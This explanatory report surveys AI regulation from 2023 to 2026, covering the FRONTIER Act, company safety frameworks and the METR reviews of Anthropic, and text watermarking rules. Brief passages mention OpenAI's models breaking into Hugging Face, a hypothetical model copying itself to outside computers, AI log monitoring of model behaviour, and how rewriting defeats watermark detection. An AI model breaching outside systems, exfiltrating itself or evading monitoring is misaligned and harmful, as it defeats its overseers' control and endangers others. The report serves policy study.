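Licensing returned to Congress in 2026 in a different form. On 23 July the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Democrat Lori Trahan and four other members of the House introduced a bill that would license the organisations that check developers, but not the models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

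The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed evaluator, which would report to the government and the company at least every six months. To get a licence, an evaluator would have to prove its independence from the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. The Commerce Department would revoke the licence if those methods became obsolete. Companies with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending would have to register before developing or operating a frontier model, but officials could not refuse registration on safety grounds.

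The bill would also give the government a form of shutdown power that SB 1047 lacked. The Commerce Secretary could order a developer to suspend a model, including its development and internal use, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and would normally cover fine-tuned versions.

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October. Its definition of catastrophe is close to the House bill's, so the two differ mainly over who decides and what proof is required.

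| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate developers? | Organisations with a Commerce Department licence | Organisations that register and certify themselves |
| How much harm counts? | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same figures |
| Who can stop a model? | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal court, if the Commerce Department proves its case |
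| Can officials set standards later? | Yes, for developers' safety frameworks and for evaluators | No |
| What happens to state laws? | It overrides those on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports | It overrides similar laws and also bars states from suspending models over catastrophic risk |

Under the draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). But a developer that disliked one evaluator's findings could still hire a more lenient one next time. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome checks at the lowest price (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

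Licensing evaluators would help with that, but it would face the same difficulty as licensing models did in 2023. Before issuing a licence, officials would have to find every element of the evaluator's plan adequate to ensure that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no accepted way to measure either the benefits or the risk. Still, officials can check an evaluator's independence and its staff's qualifications far more easily than they can certify a model. The licence would also be the main way to hold evaluators accountable, since the House bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Licensing would be slow to take effect, however, because officials would have 180 days to write the rules, and the duty to hire an evaluator might not apply until a year after the first licence.

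Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government when it seeks to stop a model. According to Hashim, the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of not stopping the model. He also thought it would probably make a court order harder to obtain than under existing law.

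The case for the court is that a hacking score can mislead, an evaluator can make mistakes, and a Secretary who can halt a company's main product with one signature could use that power against a political enemy. Hashim attributes the draft partly to Anthropic's experience as a target of the administration. But a judge without technical staff would have to weigh the same uncertain tests, under a standard that requires the danger to be imminent. If a model had begun copying itself to outside computers, a delay of days for argument could matter a great deal. The House bill's approach of acting first and reviewing afterwards suits that emergency better, provided the review is quick and real.

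Hashim considers Anthropic's draft better than the House bill on security, containment failures and AI that automates AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Lawmakers have not yet voted these ideas down. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a sponsor of the House bill, was pressing for a committee session in September and wanted to add rules on containment after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By December, Congress had enacted neither the FRONTIER Act nor anything like Anthropic's draft.

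## Company safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026: from voluntary policy to statute

Lawmakers who rejected licensing still wanted developers to follow stated rules for risky models. They settled on the safety framework, a policy each developer writes for handling its models' dangerous abilities. Anthropic voluntarily wrote the first one in September 2023. By the end of 2025, California and New York had passed laws requiring the largest developers to have such policies, and the EU's code of practice had based its safety chapter on them.

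### One threshold and its safeguard

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a weapons threshold that a model reaches when it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential.

The safeguards for that threshold are called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a name modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. The most important are classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for weapons content. Trusted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, looks for signs of misuse and guards the model's weights against theft.

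Staff test each new model and judge how close its abilities are to the threshold. Before 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if it had crossed one and the stronger safeguards were in place.

Anthropic first turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, which began soon afterwards, suggests that the company may have acted early. The participants were much like the people described in Anthropic's threshold, and AI gave them no significant advantage on the main measure. But acting early had few drawbacks, mainly some blocked questions about biology, and the trial's results did not come out until nine months after the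 release.

### From one company to Seoul

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did much to spread the idea. Then called ARC Evals, it had advised Anthropic on the first policy. A week after Anthropic published that policy, METR urged other developers to write their own. Each policy would describe the abilities its developer could handle safely with existing protections, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue until the protections improved. METR argued that people who disagreed about the odds of a catastrophe could still agree on a conditional promise, and that governments could later base rules on policies that companies had already tried.

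In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models outgrew the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

That same month, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

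The last promise went further than the White House commitments of 2023, which had not tied release decisions to test results. But each company would set its own thresholds, and no one could penalise a company that broke the promise. When the Paris summit opened, some signatories still had not published a framework.

### From veto to transparency

California's route to a framework law began with Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He then requested a report, which Bommasani and other academics wrote without taking a position on any bill. They found that the AI industry had not agreed on what to disclose, and that there was "systemic opacity" about how developers obtained data, secured their models and tested them before release. They also judged the science of evaluation too immature to support detailed safety standards. They therefore recommended policies that would generate evidence for later laws.

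The academics called this approach "trust but verify". Companies know most about their own models, so the law should use their expertise, but someone else has to check what they report. They recommended protecting whistleblowers and giving outside evaluators a legal safe harbour, because a company's published account may be incomplete. They also wanted a system for reporting harmful incidents, arguing that no safety policy can prevent every accident and that reports would show where regulators lacked the powers they needed.

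This reasoning addressed Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 lacked an empirical basis, because a disclosure law helps build one. But such a law has the same limit as the reporting duty in Biden's order: a company that never tested for a danger has nothing to disclose about it.

Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in early 2025 with protections for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. He added the framework duty after the academics' report, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Legislators had removed an audit requirement before the final vote, so the law relies more on developers' own disclosures than on outside checks.

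### What the rules require

The European code of practice had appeared that July. Its safety and security chapter has ten commitments, the first of which is to write a framework. Developers must always consider four dangers: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. They define measurable tiers of risk and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Most leading Western developers signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, so it must prove by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

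| Duty | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | A framework | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk; officials get the full text | The framework, with redactions, and a report on each new model | A framework |
| Follow | Promised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assess | Severe risks, against the company's own thresholds | Systemic risks, including the four named ones | Catastrophic risks, against the company's own thresholds | Much as in California |
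| Report incidents | No | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | No retaliation; yearly reminders to staff of how to report | Yes, with an anonymous channel at large developers | No provision of its own |
| Penalty | None | None under the code; the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

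For a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million under European law and $1 million per violation under Californian law. A company that size would worry more about publicity from a Californian lawsuit than about the fine.

The code also prescribes more of a company's internal organisation than SB 53, which requires a developer only to describe its internal governance. The code's eighth commitment requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The framework must describe who does what. Developers still needed clarification of this measure more than a year after the code came out, when the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provided a legal analysis with a detailed checklist.

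Anthropic credits its own policy with helping to shape SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU rules, according to MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of a company announcement. Anthropic has an interest in that account, but all three sets of rules do resemble its policy in using thresholds, safeguards tied to them, and a published or filed policy.

### The company writes the rule

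California and New York require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let them decide most of what it says. Neither state requires officials to approve a framework before it takes effect.

There is a good case for letting developers write their own safety frameworks and holding them to those frameworks by law. Anthropic admits in its current policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. If the company that wrote the first framework can't do this after almost three years, a legislature could hardly have done better in 2025. A company can also rewrite its policy in weeks when a new danger appears, while a statute usually takes a year or more. Also, before these laws, a developer that ignored its own framework risked only embarrassment.

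The main argument against the design is that it gives a careful lawyer reason to advise a client to promise little. A company that promises independent tests before every release breaks the law if it skips them once, while a company that promises only to "consider" independent tests complies even if it never runs any. Defenders can correctly reply that publication exposes the second company's vagueness to customers, journalists and legislators, but this helps only if those readers can tell a strict safety policy from a vague one, and the documents are long and technical.

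The EU is better placed to deal with this problem. Its AI Office can judge a developer against the AI Act's duties to evaluate models and reduce risk, whatever the developer wrote in its framework. But the Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so the office would have to defend its own limit in court.

New York might also have avoided the problem. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own policies allowed it. Later amendments replaced that ban with disclosure requirements.

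### Revisions

The effect of a law that enforces a company's own policy also depends on how easily the company can change that policy. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in 2023, one revision in 2024 and two in 2025. The July 2026 version was the ninth overall and the fifth that year.

Some changes were routine, and others weakened the companies' requirements. Anthropic's second revision of 2025 narrowed which insiders its ASL-3 safeguards had to stop from stealing a model, and it took effect eight days before the company first turned those safeguards on. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself the option to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind expanded its framework later that year by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation.

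The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training. According to Semafor, the old rule required the company to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain that the model would be safe. The new version allows more flexible responses. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

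In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and will not follow those recommendations unless other developers do too. It still promises to delay a model that passes its research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

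thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions. An insider's defence, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Both points are fair. But competition is the very pressure that a pledge to pause has to withstand, and a pledge that ends when competition becomes intense was never worth much as an assurance to outsiders.

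Anthropic's argument about competitors is also the strongest argument for a binding rule, because a rule that covers every developer removes the disadvantage of going first. Anthropic agrees, and writes that the best arrangement would probably have third parties judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. SB 53 doesn't provide for such review, and it lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

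California may not be able to enforce the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic rewrote, because the company calls it voluntary and handles SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. The statute's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies beyond those documents, but it doesn't stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise.

Companies sometimes delay their own work for safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports, citing the company's share prospectus, that Anthropic postponed training a new base model to strengthen its protection against theft of the weights. No law required the delay. Only Anthropic could have reported it, and the company had a reason to tell investors because such delays can affect its revenue.

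### A threshold for faster research

The hardest test so far came in November 2026. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because fast enough progress could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. The company considers the threshold met if a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers at comparable cost. It also considers the threshold met if there is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

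In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, which would normally take two. If compute still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also estimates how much extra research labour this speed-up is equivalent to. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its study of Anthropic, assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms. On that assumption, making discovery two or three times faster without extra computing takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Cotra's rough estimate is higher, at about tenfold, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers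 use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, but this is weak support because people judge their own productivity badly. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its finding on automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with problems of sample size and framing.

Anthropic updated this threshold again before its next report, the *Risk Report* (2026) of August, which records the change and puts the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted version and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that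 METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the Anthropic report's own figures, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

METR published a broader study the same day. Its staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. A threshold of exactly 2 is hard to apply with this much uncertainty, because a company could defend a claim to be on either side of it.

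Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one the company's whole research effort.

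Counting expectations is sensible, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for proof will respond late. Anthropic conceded in the same filings that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it had happened. But expectations are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and the material it kept METR from publishing included forecasts for future models.

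METR's access is the best evidence available on whether outside review can work, and the terms mattered a great deal. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But for the November study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company explained that the information could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, and safety-minded if faster progress is the danger, but the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's. METR had also promoted safety frameworks from the start,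 so it isn't a neutral judge of whether they work, though its willingness to contradict Anthropic in public counts for more.

Meeting the threshold does not commit Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, the company's plans include logging all critical AI development work, using AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models, ambitious security research, and outside review of its risk reports. The firmest promise of review applies only to heavily redacted reports that cover a "highly capable" model. Because Anthropic based its decision on future models and an overall pace, it could argue that no current model is "highly capable" and that this promise has not yet taken effect.

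Outsiders learned that Anthropic had met one of its most serious safety thresholds from a filing written for prospective investors. Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. California's emergency services office may know more, since SB 53 requires large developers to send it regular, confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

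### The missing standards

An outside reviewer could do more with an agreed standard for what a good framework contains. Europe planned standards for other parts of the AI Act, and in May 2023 the Commission requested them for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. But according to the European Parliament briefing, the standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one standard by October 2026.

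In response to these delays, EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, partly because companies had no standards to follow. They kept the original dates for general-purpose models, although the Commission had not even requested a standard, and the AI Office's power to fine developers took effect on schedule.

That choice can reasonably be defended. Standards bodies work by consensus over several years, and a standard for frontier evaluations written in 2024 would have missed the effects of reasoning models. The code of practice, which developers use instead, is quicker to revise. But the industry it covers had heavy input into it, and its central test, whether a developer judges its own risks acceptable, would be easier to enforce if someone other than the developer had described acceptable risk.

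The lack of agreed standards also weakens the American laws. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and accepted industry best practices. Where these don't exist, the developer can point to what its competitors do. Under the Illinois law, outside auditors can check whether a company followed its framework, but they will have little besides other companies' frameworks for judging whether its own was strict enough.

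## Watermarking and content labels, 2023 to 2026

Besides requiring safety frameworks, lawmakers have asked developers to mark what their models produce, so that people can tell whether a picture, a recording or an essay came from AI. In the White House commitments of July 2023, developers promised to mark sound and pictures but not text. EU law now requires marks on text too, and Anthropic and OpenAI began adding them in the second half of 2026.

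Text is the hardest kind of content to watermark. Software can slightly change the values of a photograph's millions of pixels without anyone noticing, but a paragraph contains only words, so a watermark has to use the places where several words would do equally well.

### Counting favoured words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one watermarking method. At each step, the software uses a secret rule, applied to the previous token, to split the model's vocabulary at random into a favoured "green" list and a "red" list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens before the model picks the next one. The split changes from token to token, so the software doesn't favour any one word throughout a text.

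The effect depends on how predictable the next word is. In one setting that Kirchenbauer and colleagues use, the boost makes each green token about 7.4 times as likely relative to the red ones. If a green word and a red word started out equally likely, the model picks the green one 88% of the time. If the red word started with a 99% chance, perhaps because it completes a famous name, the model still picks it 93% of the time. The method therefore does little damage to predictable passages, but the watermark in them is also weak.

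A detector needs the secret rule but not the model. It works out the green list at each position and counts how many of the words (strictly, the tokens) fall on it. A writer who doesn't know the rule hits the list only by chance, so the detector compares the count with chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of words, G is the number of green words, and γ (gamma) is the share of words that would be green by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words over the number expected by chance. The bottom is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation in the number of green words.

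Suppose a chatbot writes 200 words and the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary. A human writer would use 50 green words, give or take six. The chatbot uses 100, so z is about 8.2, and chance would produce such a surplus less than once in a trillion texts. If somebody then rewrites the passage and only 64 green words remain, z falls to about 2.3.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text only when z exceeds 4, so their detector would not flag the rewritten passage. Human writing should exceed that threshold about three times in 100,000. Lowering the threshold to catch the passage would also flag more human writing. A threshold of 2.3 flags about one human text in 90, so a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 110 students, compared with most likely none at a threshold of 4.

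Length matters as much as editing, because the surplus of green words grows faster with length than the random variation does. If the chatbot had written only 40 words, half of them green, z would be about 3.7, below the threshold, and the text would pass as human. The rewritten passage was 32% green. At that share, a text of about 610 words would reach the threshold, so rewriting that hides the watermark in a short answer may not hide it in a long essay.

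In tests on about 500 passages of 200 tokens each, written by a small open model, the method caught 98.4% at the threshold of 4. Most of the misses were predictable passages, often ones where the model had repeated human writing from its training data. These are good results for long, unedited text. The formula assumes that each word is an independent trial, which fails when a writer repeats a phrase that happens to be green, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

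### SynthID-Text and the Gemini trial

Google DeepMind described a different method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in 2024. Chatbots use random numbers to choose between similar words. SynthID-Text replaces each random number with one that depends on a secret key and the few preceding words, so the choices still look random but anyone with the key can recognise them. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but anyone who knows pi can check the moves afterwards.

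Google tested whether a watermark made its Gemini chatbot's writing worse by comparing how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on nearly 20 million responses, some with the watermark and some without. The differences were not statistically significant. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

The Gemini trial is strong evidence about ordinary chat, though a thumbs-up is a blunt measure of whether a legal summary or a computer program is correct. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) cites research in which other watermarks reduced models' usefulness on later tasks or their ability to follow instructions. When Anthropic announced its own version of SynthID-Text in August 2026, some people again claimed that watermarks degrade AI writing, and experts rejected the claim, according to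 *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026). The Gemini trial supports the experts on SynthID-Text, but it did not test how well the mark survives editing.

### Guessing without a key

Teachers wanted a way to identify AI writing well before most chatbots had watermarks. In January 2023 OpenAI released a classifier, a program that guessed from the writing itself whether a text came from AI. On a deliberately difficult set of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. At those rates, if AI wrote 20 of 100 essays, the classifier would on average flag about five of the AI essays and seven of the human ones, so most of the flagged essays would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

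OpenAI also had a working text watermark but did not release it, only partly because of concerns about accuracy. 3DTested reports a customer survey in which 69% of ChatGPT users thought such a tool would lead to false accusations of cheating, and 30% said they would probably switch to a rival. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to wait, since some users might leave for a developer that did not mark its text. Fairness was another reason, because a watermark could stigmatise people who write English as a second language, who often use chatbots to polish their own prose.

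In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) reviewed the main developers' practices and found that Google marked Gemini's text, OpenAI was still holding back its method over concerns about tampering and stigma, and Anthropic apparently had no method. Within a year OpenAI and Anthropic had both started marking text. Anthropic says it did so to comply with the EU AI Act, which makes this one of the clearer cases of a law changing what developers did. The technology had been available since 2023, but there had been no rule that also applied to competitors.

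### Pixels and signed labels

Images can hold more durable watermarks than text can. Google's SynthID spreads a faint pattern across the image. OpenAI adopted SynthID for its own images in May 2026 and for audio in July. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that such a watermark can survive a screenshot but carries little information.

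Provenance metadata, by contrast, is hard to forge but easy to lose. The leading standard, C2PA, is named after an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its cryptographic signature shows who issued the record and breaks if anyone alters the record. Taking a screenshot removes the record, and changing the file format or uploading the file to some websites can remove it too.

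| Method | What it survives | What defeats it | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Copying, pasting and light editing | Thorough rewriting; short or very factual passages | The developer's model probably produced some of the wording |
| Image or sound watermark | Often screenshots and resizing | Deliberate removal | The developer's tools probably produced or altered the file |
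| Signed metadata | Exact copies of the file | Screenshots, format changes, many uploads | The signer vouches for the recorded history |
| Classifier without a key | Copying and pasting | Small changes of style | The text resembles AI writing |

A negative result from any of these methods means very little. When OpenAI's public checking tool finds no mark, it gives no verdict, because the mark may have been lost or the picture may come from another company's generator. At launch, the tool recognised only OpenAI's own output.

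### The impossibility theorem

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues asked whether better engineering could make a watermark that nobody can remove. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't erase it without clearly lowering the quality of the output. A weak watermark resists only specified changes, such as copying and pasting or a limited number of edits.

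The theorem assumes that an attacker can judge whether one output answers a request as well as another. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality, and that many such changes together can reach a wide range of good answers. If both assumptions hold, strong watermarking is impossible, because an efficient attacker can, with high probability, turn a marked output into an unmarked one that is at least as good. This is true even if the key is secret and the attacker doesn't know which watermark the developer used.

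The mathematics is not in dispute, so the conclusion depends on whether the two assumptions hold. Zhang and colleagues argue that both usually do in practice, and that they become easier to meet as models improve, because a capable model is also a good judge of quality. One exception is a request with only one good answer. Small changes cannot produce another good answer, but such a request also leaves no room for a watermark.

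The theorem guarantees an equally good output, which need not have the same meaning. That is enough for a student who needs an essay worth the same grade, though it is less useful to someone who must keep a particular document intact. Zhang and colleagues think weak watermarks are still worth having, since they can make cheating or disinformation harder and help developers keep AI text out of their training data. But the result means no developer could comply with a law that required an unremovable watermark.

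### Rules in China, California and the EU

China was the first of the three to put general marking duties into effect. Its internet regulator and three other bodies issued labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Many services that generate text, voices or realistic scenes must add explicit labels, which are words, sounds or symbols that people can notice. Files must also carry implicit labels in their metadata that identify the company that produced the content. The measures encourage but do not require watermarks.

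The Chinese rules also cover uploads to platforms, where metadata usually disappears. Platforms must check uploaded files for implicit labels and tell viewers when they find one. If there is no label but the platform detects signs of AI generation, it must mark the item as suspected AI content. People who post AI content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete or forge a label. Users can still ask a service for output without an explicit label, but they must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months. Platforms that have to flag suspected AI content without a label will sometimes flag human work, as OpenAI's withdrawn classifier did.

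California's AI Transparency Act is narrower. Newsom signed it in September 2024, ten days before he vetoed SB 1047. It covers images, video and sound, but not text, from generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Companies that make these systems must embed a hidden disclosure in the content that identifies the company, the system and the time of creation. They must also offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily hard to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Because of that qualification, the law doesn't require what the impossibility theorem rules out, but it leaves courts to decide how hard removal must be.

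A 2025 amendment moved the start of the California law from January to August 2026. It also extended the law to large online platforms and to makers of cameras and phones. Platforms must show users the provenance information that a file carries, and device makers must let people record where a genuine photograph came from. If most AI fakes eventually lose their marks, a newspaper may learn more from a signed record on a real photograph than from the absence of a label on a suspicious one.

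Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark generated sound, images, video and text in a machine-readable way so that others can detect their origin. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty doesn't apply where a system only helps with standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unchanged. Organisations that use AI must visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic fakes of people, places or events. They must do the same for AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

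| Rule | Media | Who must act | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, labelling measures | Text, images, sound, video, virtual scenes | Services, platforms and people who post | 1 September 2025 |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Images, sound, video | Large providers of generative AI | 2 August 2026 |
| California, platforms | Files that carry provenance data | Large online platforms | 1 January 2027 |
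| California, cameras | Photographs, video, sound | Makers of new recording devices | 1 January 2028 |
| EU, marking of output | Text, images, sound, video | Providers of new generative AI systems | 2 August 2026 |
| EU, marking by older systems | Text, images, sound, video | Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| EU, visible labels | Deepfakes and some public-interest text | Organisations that use AI | 2 August 2026 |

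The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, created the grace period for older systems, which covered nearly every popular chatbot because they were already on the market. The period ended on 2 December, and a provider that still doesn't mark its output can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

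### The EU labelling code

Article 50 does not specify which marks are good enough. That is covered in a second code of practice, separate from the one for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, six independent experts led the drafting from September 2025, with more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments. The final text appeared on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before the duties began. The Commission's legal guidelines on Article 50 followed on 20 July, 13 days before they began.

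The drafters accepted the main lesson of the research, that no single marking technique is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable all at once (Jones Day, *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Signatories must therefore use at least two layers of marking where necessary, such as signed metadata and a watermark. This is sensible for pictures, since the watermark can survive a screenshot that destroys the metadata. It helps less with text, because a paragraph pasted into an email loses any label on the original file and keeps only the watermark.

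Providers must also offer a way to check content, and the code lists users, researchers, journalists and public authorities among those who should be able to do so. The code also gives organisations that publish AI content an optional EU icon and advice on where to put it. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate. Signatories can therefore use it to demonstrate compliance, but it doesn't carry the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. Companies that don't sign must convince the authorities that their own methods are good enough.

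By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, and 103 of them had signed the section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Meta. Meta had refused to sign the code for general-purpose models, and probably signed this one because marking output costs a developer much less than assessing systemic risks. xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek and the image company Midjourney were not on the provider list. The Act still binds them where they offer generative AI systems in Europe, but users have less information about how they mark content.

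### Two ways to comply

Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to the same article. Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide because it had no dependable way to limit the watermark to Europe. By early December it listed 19 models with text marks, going back to Claude Opus 3. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable when a programmer changes the settings that control randomness, because the watermark key works by influencing the model's random choices and has no effect when the model always picks its most likely next word.

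OpenAI started watermarking text in October, using a watermark it calls textGrain, but only for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. Customers who build on its models through the API can opt in from any country (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations", and the company's tests showed that editing can weaken the signal.

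Both choices have drawbacks. Anthropic's global mark applies even to people whose governments never asked for it. OpenAI's regional mark leaves most ChatGPT text unmarked, and that text can still circulate in Europe. A European teacher who finds no mark in an essay can't rule out that the student used ChatGPT, because the text may have come from a friend's account in another country.

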